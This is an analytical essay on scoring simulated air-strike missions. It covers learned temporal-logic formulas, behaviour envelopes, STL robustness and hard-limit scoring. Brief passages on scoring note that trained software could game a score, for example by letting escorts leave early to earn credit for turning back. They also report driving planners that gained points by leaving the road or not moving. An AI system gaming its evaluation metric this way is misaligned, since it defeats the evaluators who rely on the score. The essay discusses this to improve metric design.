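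Shah and colleagues had a reason to favour longer formulas. They also tested a simpler likelihood that depends only on whether the formula agrees with the label. In an artificial task, in which an agent had to visit several points and avoid threats, this version tended to settle on simple formulas that captured little of the task. This makes sense when all the examples are acceptable, because a formula that allows everything fits them perfectly. The strike data included rejected missions, which can expose a formula that is too lenient, so a bonus for length was less necessary. The published strike results do not include the simpler likelihood, so it is unclear how many needless clauses it would have avoided.

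The method sometimes inferred a rule from what was only a habit. This happened even in the dinner-table experiment, where people set a table 71 times under a known specification. With the tree prior and all 71 examples, the most probable formula required the fork to be placed before the spoon, although the specification did not. Only four examples violated this supposed rule. The team had set the penalties so that one violation would cancel the support of four examples that satisfied a formula, but four violations were evidently not enough to remove the requirement.

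The method recovered the correct specifications, or came close, in most of the artificial and dinner-table tests. But one reviewer, whose comments NeurIPS (2018) published with the original paper, noted that the test problems were not the kind used to motivate the method, and asked for more complex ones. The strike was a much harder test and had no known answer.

### From probabilities to a verdict

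Nearly all of the 8.3 million formulas have a negligible probability, so the program does not need to check them all. Instead, it samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with one formula, then repeatedly proposes a random change and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions. It usually moves to the more probable formula but sometimes accepts a less probable one, so that it does not get stuck. Over time, the share of steps it spends on a formula approximates that formula's probability. The team drew 10,000 samples and used 100 as a warm-up.

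To judge a new mission, the program checks it against every formula in the sample and weights the results by probability. Craven and colleagues count the mission as successful if the formulas it satisfies hold at least half of the total probability. They could also set a higher threshold and withhold the verdict when the result is close. This would help in a debrief because the commander could concentrate on the doubtful missions.

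However, a lopsided vote shows only that the surviving formulas agree. If they all contain the same unnecessary clause, they can unanimously reject a good mission, and a confidence threshold would not send that mission back to the commander.

### Scores on missions the program had not seen

The team tested the formulas with four-fold cross-validation. It split the missions into four groups of six, fitted the formulas to 18 missions, tested them on the remaining six, and repeated this until each group had been used for testing.

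For comparison, the team trained four versions of a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. In the conference paper, Craven and colleagues tested the networks by leaving out one mission at a time, so each network trained on 23 missions instead of 18. The counts below are calculated from their published accuracies. The F1 scores come from the journal article by Shah and colleagues, which describes four-fold tests for both methods. The formulas' F1 scores are for the chain prior.

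| Objective | Networks: correct out of 24 held-out missions | Formulas: correct out of 24 held-out missions | Formulas: correct out of the 24 missions used for fitting | Networks: held-out F1 | Formulas: held-out F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 16 | 16 | 23 | 0.533 | 0.674 |
| Target destroyed in the TOT window | 16 | 17 | 22 | 0.533 | 0.712 |
| Friendly losses | 15 | 21 | 23 | 0.481 | 0.877 |

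All four networks predicted the most common verdict for every mission. For air superiority, they always predicted "achieved", which matched the commander's verdict in 16 of the 24 missions. The formulas also matched it in 16. For the target objective, the formulas were right in one more mission than the networks, which is too small a difference to mean much in a sample of 24. The formulas were clearly better only for friendly losses, where they were right in 21 missions and the networks in 15.

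The formulas look better on F1, which combines how many of the missions with a given verdict the program finds and how often it is right when it gives that verdict. The team calculated F1 for "achieved" and "failed" and averaged the two scores, weighted by how common each verdict was. A network that never predicts "failed" scores zero for that verdict. The formulas get credit for recognising some of the failures, and they deserve it because a debriefing tool that never finds a failure is useless.

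The formulas erred mostly by rejecting good missions. If both papers describe the same air-superiority test, 16 correct verdicts and an F1 of 0.674 allow only two splits of the eight errors. The formulas either failed five missions that the commander had passed and passed three that he had failed, or failed seven that he had passed and passed one that he had failed. For friendly losses, the published figures imply that all three errors were in missions with the more common verdict, which was probably "achieved" because only two of the 12 variants were designed to have heavy losses. If so, the formulas rejected three missions that had stayed within the loss limit.

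Needless clauses would produce exactly this kind of error, since an additional clause can make a formula fail a mission but never pass one.

Craven and colleagues nevertheless report accuracies of 0.92 to 0.96 in their abstract. For the objectives, those figures come from formulas fitted to all 24 missions and scored on the same missions. The template can therefore describe most of the commander's verdicts after the fact, but these figures don't measure how well the formulas would predict his next one. For air superiority, the number of correct verdicts falls from 23 to 16 on unseen missions. When the team chose the final design for its debriefing tool, it compared the formulas' fitted scores with the networks' held-out scores. The formulas led by 0.958 to 0.667 for air superiority, but that lead disappears when both methods are tested on unseen missions.

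Even the held-out scores may be too high, because the team had run most variants twice. If one run was in the training set and its near-copy was in the test set, the program had already been trained on a very similar mission and the commander's verdict on it. Neither paper describes keeping both runs in the same set. Leaving out one mission at a time has the same problem, although it made no difference to networks whose output did not depend on their input.

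The networks were also a weak baseline. Shah and colleagues report that the networks could not reach high accuracy even on the training missions, and suggest that a larger or different network may be needed. Comparing the formulas with a simple rule would be more informative, such as one based only on the proposition that best matches the verdicts. For friendly losses, the obvious candidate is the 25% limit itself, which requires no learning.

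### The formulas and their surplus clauses

The team then fitted the formulas to all 24 missions and published the most probable one for each objective. The two papers number the objectives differently, so the table names them in words.

| Objective | Always | Eventually | In order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | Friendly losses stay below 25%; the enemy never fires at or shoots down a striker | Three-quarters of the enemy aircraft are down; the strikers are on target; they release their weapons | Half the enemy aircraft are down before weapon release |
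| Target destroyed in the TOT window | Friendly losses stay below 50%; the enemy never shoots down a striker | All enemy aircraft are down; the strikers are on target; they release their weapons; they hit the target | All enemy aircraft are down before the TOT window closes |
| Friendly losses | Friendly losses stay below 25%; the enemy never fires at or shoots down a striker | Three-quarters of the enemy aircraft are down; the strikers are on target; they release their weapons | None |

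Written in LTL, the air-superiority formula is

G L and G ¬A and G ¬D and F R and F T and F E75 and (¬R U E50)

where L means that friendly losses are below 25%, A that the enemy has fired at a striker, D that the enemy has shot one down, R that the strikers have released their weapons, and T that they are in the on-target phase. E50 and E75 mean that enemy losses have reached 50% and 75%.

This is the most plausible of the three formulas. It requires the strikers to be protected and the escorts to weaken the enemy before the attack. But it also includes the limit on friendly losses, which is a separate objective. If ground missiles shoot down five SEAD aircraft on the way home, the force fails both that objective and air superiority, even if the strikers were never in danger. A debrief that lists both failures would count one event twice.

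A more obvious fault in the target formula is that it requires the force to shoot down every enemy aircraft before the TOT window closes. Strikers could hit the right target on time and return safely, but the mission would still fail under the formula if one enemy fighter were still patrolling elsewhere. Both papers acknowledge that this requirement seems unnecessary.

The fitting results explain how the clause about enemy losses could remain in the formula. The formula disagreed with the commander on only two of the 24 missions, so every other mission he passed must have satisfied all its clauses, including this one. Enemy aircraft therefore survived in at most two of the successful attacks, and the program had almost no examples of a strike succeeding while an enemy fighter was still flying.

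The same formula requires both strikers to survive, but the target is still destroyed if a missile brings down a striker on the way home. A commander might want to fail such a mission overall for losing an aircraft, while still recording that it achieved this objective.

Five of the six clauses in the friendly-loss formula are unnecessary. If the force turns back at the border and lands with all 18 aircraft intact, it still fails the formula's test for limiting losses, because the strikers did not release their weapons and the enemy did not lose three-quarters of its aircraft. Shah and colleagues say that the program included the clauses about weapons and enemy losses because these outcomes often accompanied success.

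The likelihood makes this outcome hard to avoid. Suppose the commander passed 15 missions and failed nine, and both the correct one-clause formula and a six-clause formula matched his verdict on all 24. The one-clause formula would get a weight of 2^24 and the six-clause formula slightly more than 2^90, which is nearly 10^20 times as much. The prior also gives more weight to formulas with more clauses, which would widen the gap.

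### Inspecting and deleting clauses

Craven and colleagues reply that the formulas are transparent, so a user can find extraneous requirements and remove them by "simply deleting" the clauses. This is a real advantage over a neural network. The team saw by reading the formula that it associated a successful strike with the destruction of every enemy aircraft, but they might never have noticed if a network had learned the same association. Deletion is also predictable, because it can turn failures into passes but never the reverse.

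However, the scores are for the unedited formulas, and neither paper reports how many missions the shortened formulas would judge correctly. Deleting a surplus clause might fix the false rejections, but it might also remove something useful.

The clause about the TOT window may be such a case. No listed proposition refers to the window itself, so this clause may be the only one that rejects late strikes. If an engineer deletes it because of its odd wording, the formula could start to pass late strikes. It would be better to add a proposition for the window and refit the formula.

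A user reading the formula may not notice that a clause is missing. A strange clause is visible on the page, but to notice that no clause protects civilian aircraft, the user has to imagine a mission that satisfies the whole formula and is still unacceptable.

People are not very good at this kind of reasoning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people on specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can include numbers and time limits. Each participant saw 30 specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag. For each one, the participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Participants answered 45% correctly on average.

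The participants tended to approve the specifications. When a specification allowed losing plans, they were wrong more often than right, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Presenting the specification in English or as a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference.

A mission commander has some advantages over these participants. He knows air combat, and deciding whether "all enemy aircraft are down" belongs in his standard is easier than predicting every plan that a specification allows. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against his ability to find surplus clauses. It raises more concern about his ability to find gaps, because he does then have to consider everything that the formula permits, and a tendency to approve is most dangerous there.

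Training might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, improves people's ability to validate specifications. The LFE papers do not test whether commanders, or anyone outside the team, can edit the learned formulas correctly.

Whoever makes the edit also needs the authority to make it. For friendly losses, an engineer can remove the clause about weapon release based on the wording of the objective, because an aircraft that comes home has not been lost, whether or not it dropped a bomb. For air superiority, the wording doesn't show whether to remove the requirement to shoot down three-quarters of the enemy aircraft. That requirement may be an accident of the data, or it may be what this commander expects. American doctrine does not require it, but that doesn't justify removing it, because the program was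 supposed to learn this commander's standard.

If the engineer deletes it anyway, the formula becomes partly the engineer's standard but is still attributed to the commander. The commander should approve the edit, and the team should keep the old formula, the reason for the change and the verdicts it affects. Otherwise, reviewers of later missions can't tell which requirements came from the labels and which came from the editing.

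### What one commander's verdicts can establish

All the labels came from one F-22 pilot, so the results show at best how well the formulas reproduce his judgement of variations on one simulated strike, not whether other mission commanders share that judgement.

Even the scores are hard to interpret without a second set of judgements. If two experienced commanders would disagree about air superiority in eight of the 24 missions, a program that matches one of them 16 times does as well as the other commander would, but if they would disagree in only one mission, 16 matches is a poor result. A panel of raters could supply this benchmark, as could the same commander by judging the missions again a few weeks later without seeing his earlier answers.

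The team could check the friendly-loss labels without additional experts by counting the losses in all 24 missions and comparing them with the commander's verdicts. Craven and colleagues set the limit at less than 25%, while Shah and colleagues state that losses should not exceed 25%. With 18 aircraft, both limits allow four losses but not five. If a verdict did not match the count, the commander either made a mistake or applied a different rule from the written one.

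The answer would also affect what the formula is for. If he had miscounted, the program should follow the written limit and ignore the label. But if he passed a mission with five losses because the script had made the enemy unusually strong, his verdict contains information that the written objective lacks. The team would have to ask him for his reasons, since the label is only one word.

The commander's judgements of air superiority cannot be checked against a count, but the formula can still be useful as a draft of his standard. He can read that it requires three-quarters of the enemy aircraft to be shot down and realise that he would accept less. The formula does not need to be highly accurate for this, because he remains the judge. Using it in his place would require evidence from missions and commanders that the program had not seen during fitting.

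### Shorter formulas, better models and better questions

Later research still starts from the same basic task, which *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover (2025)* describes as finding a formula that separates positive from negative traces. The paper notes that this is computationally hard. With only 24 missions, many different formulas may also separate the missions equally well, so a method needs some way to choose among the formulas.

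Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, prefer the smallest formula whose errors stay within a chosen limit. If that limit allowed one wrong verdict in 24, and the 25% rule disagreed with the commander on at most one mission, a program of this kind would not need to add clauses about weapons or enemy losses. But it could omit something important. If the target was hit and the strikers returned safely in every accepted mission, and neither happened in any rejected mission, either condition alone would separate the two groups, and the shortest formula would leave out the other.

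Fahim and colleagues also allow for mistakes in the recorded trace by considering all traces that differ from it in no more than a set number of true or false values. They report that this recovers formulas closer to the correct ones than existing methods do when the data are uncertain. The method could help when a phase label is wrong for a few moments. It is less suited to the propositions about losses and hits, because these stay changed after the event. If the recorder misses the destruction of the target with 1,000 steps left in the mission, that one mistake puts 1,000 wrong values in the trace.

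Another approach models how behaviour arises instead of counting clauses. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) calculates how likely an agent would be to behave as observed if it were trying to satisfy a given specification. The method needs no labels. In the paper's example, wind pushes an agent off course, but an observer can still infer where it was trying to go. Adding a clause that any behaviour would satisfy does not make the observed behaviour more likely under such a model, because the clause does not change what the agent would do.

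This addresses the problem with the script directly, but it requires a probabilistic model of the environment with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the observer. Building one for 18 aircraft and a reacting enemy would be a major project. The planted failures are another obstacle. Engineers deliberately made some aircraft do the wrong thing, and treating those aircraft as if they were trying to meet the commander's standard would teach the program the wrong standard.

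Choosing the missions more carefully is the most practical way to address the surplus clauses. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps every formula that is consistent with the labels so far. The program constructs a trace on which its current choice and another of these formulas disagree, then asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas.

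In the strike, one formula might require only a timely hit on the target, while another also requires the destruction of every enemy aircraft. A mission in which the strikers hit the target on time but an enemy fighter survives distinguishes the two. If the commander passes it, the extra requirement is wrong. The commander therefore decides whether the clause belongs without having to read any logic.

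More runs of the original scripts would be a slow way to find such missions. Roy and Huang tested this in small simulated environments such as a taxi game, using randomly generated behaviour to try to expose 135 wrong formulas that an incomplete search had produced. They caught three with up to 60 random tests per formula, and 21 with up to 300. The wrong and correct formulas usually gave the same verdict because the situations that separated them were rare.

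When their program compared all the rivals, it found a correct formula for every one of 36 test specifications. Beyond an initial ten questions, it needed an average of 6.2 more when it could construct any trace, and 2.5 more when the trace had to be possible in the environment. Some searches involved as many as 5.1 million formulas, close to the 8.3 million in the strike template. But the test specifications were much shorter than the commander's, and the program could construct its traces automatically. In JSAF, engineers would have to produce a mission that matches each requested trace, and random outcomes might spoil several attempts.

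Roy and Huang also tested hints about the type of requirement the teacher had in mind. When the program used the hints only to decide which formulas to compare first, it still found the answer when the hints were wrong. When it used them to exclude formulas, wrong hints reduced its success rate to between 54% and 74%. This suggests a cautious way to handle a clause that looks unnecessary. The engineer flags it, the team builds a mission that violates only that clause, and the commander judges the mission before anyone deletes the clause.

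The teacher in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake. Roy and Huang leave human teachers and incorrect labels to future work. The learner discards every formula that conflicts with a label, so a single wrong label could permanently eliminate the correct formula. With a human commander, the team would need to repeat the decisive missions and keep the rival formulas until the commander's answers were consistent.

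## Graded scoring when every aircraft follows the plan and the mission fails

The commander in the JSAF study could rate an objective only as achieved or failed, and the learned formulas used the same two outcomes. Such scoring works badly when nobody makes an obvious mistake and the force still loses. Phillips, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Envelopes for Defining Performance Metrics in Complex Scenarios*, propose scoring these missions by degree. Most of the team worked for military research and training offices or for Soar Technology, a software company, and one member teaches weapons and tactics to crews of a Navy electronic-attack jet.

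A behaviour envelope has three parts. The context defines the situations the envelope applies to, the expectations describe what the aircraft should do in them, and a scoring function turns the match between the two into a number.

The idea comes from software testing. A programmer can attach an assertion to a line of code, for example that the velocity must be greater than zero, and a monitor reports every run in which it isn't. A short list of assertions can still catch faults, so engineers can concentrate on the parts that matter most. A pilot plans, flies and makes sense of the situation all at once, so there is no line of code to attach an assertion to. The envelope attaches its assertions to the context instead, which can include things an outside observer cannot see, such as what the pilot believes or intends.

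Phillips and colleagues accept that experts can judge simple scenarios effectively and consistently, since these often have one correct decision. They argue that scenarios with more aircraft have no single correct decision. Goals compete, so doing better on one means doing worse on another, and competence is a matter of degree. Experts with different priorities therefore judge the same mission differently.

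That is a good argument for grading trade-offs, such as how much risk to accept for a better chance of hitting the target, but a weaker one for grading compliance with rules. A pilot either identified an aircraft before shooting at it or did not, however many other aircraft were in the air.

### Four pilots who did their jobs

In the paper's example, four blue aircraft face three surface-to-air missile sites and a ground target. Under the plan, Blue 1, Blue 2 and Blue 3 each destroy one missile site, and Blue 4 then destroys the ground target. The briefing covers every known threat.

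Blue 1, 2 and 3 destroy their sites, use up their weapons and leave on the planned route. Three red aircraft that were not in the briefing then arrive, and Blue 4 meets them alone. Phillips and colleagues assume that Blue 4 now has practically no chance of hitting the target. It can either turn back or fight and be shot down.

A program that checks whether the pilots followed the plan would find nothing wrong up to this point. *Requirements for Future SAFs* (Wray, Priest and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on simulated forces, sorts behaviour by whether it follows doctrine, whether a human pilot might do it, and whether it serves the mission. It counts the rules of the particular exercise as doctrine and assumes, for simplicity, that behaviour which follows doctrine also serves the mission. Its classification therefore has no category for Blue 1, 2 and 3, who followed the plan and left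 the striker unprotected. A pilot who ignored the briefing and stayed back to help would be classified as breaking doctrine but serving the mission.

Phillips and colleagues give each individual decision a sign but no numerical score. The points in the table are invented to show how a total would work.

| Decision or result | Sign in the paper | Invented points |
|---|---|---|
| Blue 1, 2 and 3 each destroy a missile site | Positive | +2 each |
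| Blue 1, 2 and 3 each continue as briefed without protecting Blue 4 | Negative | −1 each |
| Blue 4 turns back | Positive | +1 |
| Blue 4 fights and the enemy shoots it down | Slightly negative | −1 |

If Blue 4 turns back, the total is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. If it fights, the total is 2. Both totals are positive although the force never hit its target. If each unprotected departure scored −3 instead of −1, the first total would be −2, yet every score would keep the sign the paper gives it. The signs alone therefore aren't enough to judge whether the pilots did well.

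Phillips and colleagues also don't settle what Blue 1, 2 and 3 should have done. When the briefed threats are the only threats, they describe the decision to continue and leave as correct. They give the same decision a negative score once the red aircraft enter the example, but insist that it is not definitively incorrect. Later, in the part of the example on collective decisions, they again list the departures as correct.

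The difference should depend on what the three pilots knew. In one passage, the red aircraft arrive just after Blue 1, 2 and 3 have left, so the pilots could not have reacted. In another, the new threats emerge after the three have committed to their targets, when there might still have been time to change the plan. An envelope's context can include what the pilots knew, but the example omits it. If software flies the aircraft, an evaluator could log its estimate of the threats at each moment, which is much harder to do with a human pilot's beliefs.

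### Why no single decision explains the loss

A debrief like Red Flag's, which traces problems to individual pilots, has little to work with here.

Blue 4 fails to hit the target whichever option it takes. If Blue 1 alone had stayed behind, it would have had no weapons left. If it had saved its weapons for a possible air fight, its missile site would still have been working when Blue 4 came in. The same applies to Blue 2 and Blue 3. The strike could have succeeded only if several aircraft had acted differently together, for example by dealing with the red aircraft before attacking the sites.

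So Phillips and colleagues add an envelope for the whole force's use of time, fuel and weapons. At each moment, the analyst compares the strength of the two sides and values every possible assignment of blue aircraft to threats and targets. The best assignment changes as aircraft move and new threats appear. The collective score is the time between when the force used its resources and when it would have been best to use them.

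Suppose Blue 1, 2 and 3 release their weapons at minute 20, but under the best schedule the force would have waited until minute 26 because of the red aircraft. The six-minute gap is scored against the force and not against any pilot, because each pilot released at the planned time.

The planner gave every aircraft a target and kept none in reserve, and the mission commander presumably approved this schedule. The example scores only the pilots, so it supports the conclusion that no single pilot caused the failure, but not that no single person did. In a debrief, the collective score should lead to questions about the plan instead of spreading the blame evenly over the four pilots who followed it.

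The six-minute gap does not show that the plan was bad, either, because the best schedule in this run depends on red fighters that the briefing did not mention. Suppose the briefed plan succeeds whenever no unexpected fighters appear and fails whenever they do. An alternative plan that keeps one aircraft in reserve succeeds in half of the missions where they appear, but fails in 10% of the others because it has one aircraft fewer for the missile sites. If unexpected fighters appear in one mission in 20, the briefed plan succeeds 95% of the time and the alternative 88%. The briefed plan is better until they appear in more than one mission in six.

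As with the two routes home, a fair score has to use what the force knew at the time. Phillips and colleagues describe a tool that could help calculate such a score. It takes a scenario template, draws different values for its settings and runs the variations in NGTS, the Navy's threat simulation. An analyst could vary the arrival of the red aircraft and see which plan still works. But the analyst has to specify how often unexpected fighters appear, so the result would still depend on someone's estimate of the enemy.

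### A method without results

The abstract describes an analysis of many labelled, simulated runs of a defensive counter-air mission, in which aircraft defend airspace against attack. The body does not include this analysis. It has a hand-worked example of the small strike above, and the conclusion lists a data corpus and a library of envelopes as future work.

The paper therefore has no scores from recorded missions, no comparison with a commander's verdicts and no test of whether two experts would write similar envelopes. Phillips and colleagues say that earlier work has used envelopes to assess individual pilots and that they have a first set of measures for air intercepts, but the method has not been tested on groups.

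They also claim that envelopes make evaluation objective. A program would give the same run the same score every time, which a tired expert might not, but the score still depends on the contexts, expectations and points that experts choose. An expert who thinks preserving aircraft matters most will score Blue 4 more generously for turning back than one who thinks the target matters most.

Envelopes are still better than unexplained verdicts because they show the expert opinion behind each score. A second expert can see that turning back earns one point and argue that it should earn three.

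Like a list of assertions, a set of envelopes can be useful without being complete. This makes it easy to start, but an evaluator can easily take a high score to mean that the whole mission was acceptable. If no envelope covers a civilian jet, shooting one down does not lower the score, which was also true under the learned formulas.

### Measuring the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) allows more exact grading because its formulas can include numbers and time limits. *SpecGuard* (2024), a paper on protecting robotic vehicles from attack, uses STL for mission rules such as staying within a set distance of a route. For a strike, the analyst can write F[a,b] H, which means that the weapon hits the target at some moment between times a and b. A commander can then read the time-on-target window directly from the formula.

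An STL formula can give both a yes-or-no verdict on a run and a robustness value, which measures the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes robustness as roughly how far the recorded values could shift before the verdict changed.

For a condition of the form "value at most limit", robustness is a margin, the limit minus the value, as *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" acts as "and" across every moment, so it takes the smallest margin, while "eventually" takes the largest. The run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

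In the 18-aircraft strike, for example, the limit on losses is written as G (losses ≤ 25%). The margin is smallest at the end, when losses are highest.

| Aircraft lost | Share of the force | Verdict | Robustness, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Pass | +25.0 |
| 4 | 22.2% | Pass | +2.8 |
| 5 | 27.8% | Fail | −2.8 |
| 9 | 50.0% | Fail | −25.0 |

A quarter of 18 is 4.5 aircraft, so four and five losses are equally far from the limit. The plain verdict gives the mission with four losses the same result as the one that lost no aircraft, and the mission with five the same result as the one that lost half the force. Robustness differs only slightly between the missions with four and five losses. The fixed loss levels that Craven and colleagues used cannot distinguish five losses from eight.

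A robustness of +2.8 points leaves no room for another loss, because each aircraft makes up 5.6% of this force. In a force of eight, two losses would be exactly 25%, giving a robustness of zero. That score alone would not show whether the mission passed, because it would pass under a limit of "no more than 25%" but fail under "less than 25%".

Combining conditions can make the score depend on the units of each margin. Suppose a force loses four aircraft and hits the target with 1.5 minutes to spare. If the analyst measures losses in percentage points, the margins are 2.8 for losses and 1.5 for timing, and the smaller one, timing, sets the combined score. If the analyst measures losses as a fraction, the loss margin becomes 0.028 and sets the score instead. The mission passes either way, but a ranking of passing missions could change with the units. Dividing each margin by a reference amount,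 such as one aircraft or one minute, removes this dependence, but the analyst must then decide how many minutes count the same as one aircraft.

STL can also measure the state of a whole force, including the reserve that Blue 4 lacked. The margin here is the number of other blue aircraft near Blue 4 that still have weapons, minus the number of red aircraft that can reach Blue 4, and it must never fall below zero. It is +3 before the attack on the missile sites, zero once Blue 1, 2 and 3 have used their weapons, and −3 when the red aircraft arrive.

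Unlike the final result, this measure shows that the force had already used up its protection before the first red aircraft appeared. An evaluator can see this without hindsight, and would see the same lack of protection in a lucky run in which no red aircraft came. The measure is crude because it treats all aircraft and weapons as equal. A commander might also reasonably accept a margin of zero for a few minutes, but that would be a decision about risk, which the commander could make before the mission.

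### When success pays for a violation

Phillips and colleagues suggest that the individual score could be a weighted sum. Sums are easy to compute and explain, but they have a serious weakness when the evaluator cares about some events far more than others.

In one of the JSAF variants, an escort shoots down a civilian jet. A scoring rule might give the force 10 points for hitting the target, five for hitting it on time, one for each enemy aircraft it shoots down, and −15 for the civilian jet. A force that hits the target on time and shoots down eight enemy aircraft and one civilian jet then scores 10 + 5 + 8 − 15 = 8. A force that shoots down three enemy aircraft and then turns back because it cannot identify an aircraft near the target scores 3, so it ranks below the force that shot down the civilian jet.

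A penalty of 30 would fix this comparison, but a larger force with three targets to destroy could earn enough points from them to outweigh it.

Robustness under "and" is determined by the worst margin, so beating the loss limit by a wide margin cannot make up for violating another condition. The drawback is that improving every condition except the worst one does not raise the score.

Research on self-driving cars offers evidence of what happens when software pursues a weighted sum of goals. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) took a planner that had learned from human driving and trained it further with different ways of combining its goals. They tested the resulting planners on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that scores driving plans on rules such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable surface, and on qualities such as progress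 along the route.

| Training | Stayed on the drivable surface | No at-fault collision | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting planner | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.836 |
| Sum with equal weights | 62.5% | 89.1% | 0.968 |
| Sum with 80% of the weight on the drivable surface | 64.3% | 88.7% | 0.967 |
| Rules as separate constraints | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.796 |

With the equal-weight sum, the planner made more progress but left the road more often. Putting most of the weight on staying on the road barely helped. Girgis and colleagues explain that when the parts of a sum have different scales, the parts that vary most can dominate the total, whatever their weights. When they put the parts on a common scale before adding them, the same weights kept 76.5% of plans on the drivable surface, still slightly fewer than with the starting planner.

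These numbers come from training cars and don't measure how often an aircraft would break a rule, but the same arithmetic applies to judging air missions. Enemy losses might vary from none to 18 across runs, while civilian losses are nearly always zero. An analyst who adds the two will mostly rank the runs by enemy losses, even with weights that appear to put civilians first.

### Hard limits around a graded score

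An obvious reply is to take the gravest violations out of the sum. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan driving benchmark, does this by multiplying a weighted sum by separate scores for a few critical rules. The first version of NAVSIM uses a similar formula, which *CLOVER* (2026) gives as

N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

N is the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, D for staying on the drivable surface, P for progress, T for keeping a safe time from a collision, and C for comfort. If N or D is zero, the whole score is zero, whatever the other scores are. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark that also multiplies its scores, explains that completing the route should not hide unsafe driving.

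A strike could have the score

I × Z × (6H + 2S + 2W) / 10

Here, I is 0 if a friendly weapon shoots down an aircraft that is not hostile and 1 otherwise, and Z is 0 if the force enters a prohibited area and 1 otherwise. H is 1 if the force hits the target, W is 1 if it does so within the window, and S is the share of the force that survives. The mission that shot down the civilian jet now scores 0. The four-aircraft strike scores 0.2 if Blue 4 turns back and 0.15 if it fights and is destroyed. This order seems sensible because it ranks a failed but careful mission above a successful one that killed civilians.

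But a force that never takes off also scores 0.2, because it breaks no rule and loses no aircraft. *CaRL* (2025) reports the same problem in training driving software, where a car that did not drive earned the best possible scores for speed, comfort and time to collision. nuPlan has a multiplier for making progress, which takes the reward away from a car that stays put. A similar multiplier in the strike would give zero to the force that stayed at home, but also to Blue 4 for turning back from a hopeless fight.

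The context in a behaviour envelope is most useful here. The evaluator can give credit for turning back only when an unescorted striker faces a superior force, so a force that stays on the ground gets none. This remedy is less reliable if a developer trains software on the score, because the software could learn to create those conditions, for instance by letting its escorts leave early.

The evaluator also has to choose which rules can reduce a score to zero. DriveHierarchy gives zero for that part of the safety score if the car hits a pedestrian, but applies a multiplier of 0.2 for hitting another vehicle and 0.3 for hitting a fixed object. These values reflect a judgement that hitting a vehicle is worse than hitting a fixed object but should not cancel everything else. An evaluator of air missions would have to make the same choice for violations as different as entering a no-fly zone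 by a few hundred metres and shooting down an airliner.

NAVSIM's second version cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recorded scene broke the same rule, so that software isn't punished for something the situation made reasonable, such as crossing a line to pass an obstacle. An air-mission evaluator might similarly excuse an aircraft that enters a prohibited area to escape a missile if experienced pilots would do the same. The exemption would be dangerous for misidentification, because software that shoots down a civilian jet should not get a better score just because a human pilot made the same mistake.

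Another drawback of multiplying is that a force that commits one grave violation scores zero, the same as a force that commits ten. Girgis and colleagues found that training directly on such a product lowered the planner's overall score from 0.651 to 0.612, because the planner gets little guidance once any rule has brought the product to zero. This is acceptable if the evaluator only has to reject the mission. For a debrief, the evaluator should also keep the separate scores, as DriveHierarchy does. The evaluator could also rank the rules, comparing two missions on the gravest rule first and moving to the next only if they tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this kind of ordering to motion planning.

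Not every limit in the commander's objectives should become a multiplier. If exceeding 25% losses set the score to zero, the small difference between four lost aircraft and five would again decide whether the mission scored zero. Losses also depend partly on the enemy and on luck, so they can stay in the graded part of the score. A hard limit is fairer for something the crew or software controls, such as firing only after identification.

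A "hard" constraint may still permit some violations. Girgis and colleagues required their planner to obey each rule in 99% of cases, and their best version kept only 92.8% of its plans on the drivable surface. If the same 99% target applied to a rule against shooting down civilian aircraft, it would allow violations in up to ten of every thousand missions.

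## Comparing machine-generated behaviour with behaviour written by professionals

Formulas and point scores both require an expert to put expectations into words. An evaluator can avoid part of this work by judging whether new behaviour is about as good as behaviour an air force already uses. Toubman (2020) tried this with simulated enemy fighters in *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University. A learning program generated the behaviour of groups of four opponents, and Dutch instructor pilots rated it alongside behaviour written by professionals.

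The task was smaller than a large-force exercise. Four simulated fighters fought four human pilots beyond visual range, and neither side had a ground target. Toubman wanted to know whether the simulated fighters were suitable opponents for training those pilots. He took his definition of validation from the US Department of Defense. Under that definition, as under the department's accreditation rules, a verdict applies to one intended use.

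### How the program learned

The professionals had written their models in Smart Bandits, a Dutch tool for programming simulated opponents. Each model is a finite-state machine, which means the aircraft is always in one state and events move it to another. Detecting an enemy, for example, can move it from "patrol" to "approach".

*Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2016) adapts a learning method called dynamic scripting to finite-state machines. The program has several versions of some states, each with a weight. Before a simulated fight, it picks one version of every state and is more likely to pick versions with higher weights. It raises the weights of the versions it used after a good result and lowers them after a bad one. The program only recombines pieces that experts have written, so an instructor can still read the result.

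For the validation study, Toubman took the states from the professional models and added variants with a few changed values. For example, a state with a 90-degree turn in one direction could have a variant with a 90-degree turn in the other. The learning team fought 40 automated fights against scripted opponents in one formation and 40 against the same opponents in another. It received a reward of 1 for defeating the other team and 0 otherwise. The program then kept the version of each state with the highest weight and broke ties at random.

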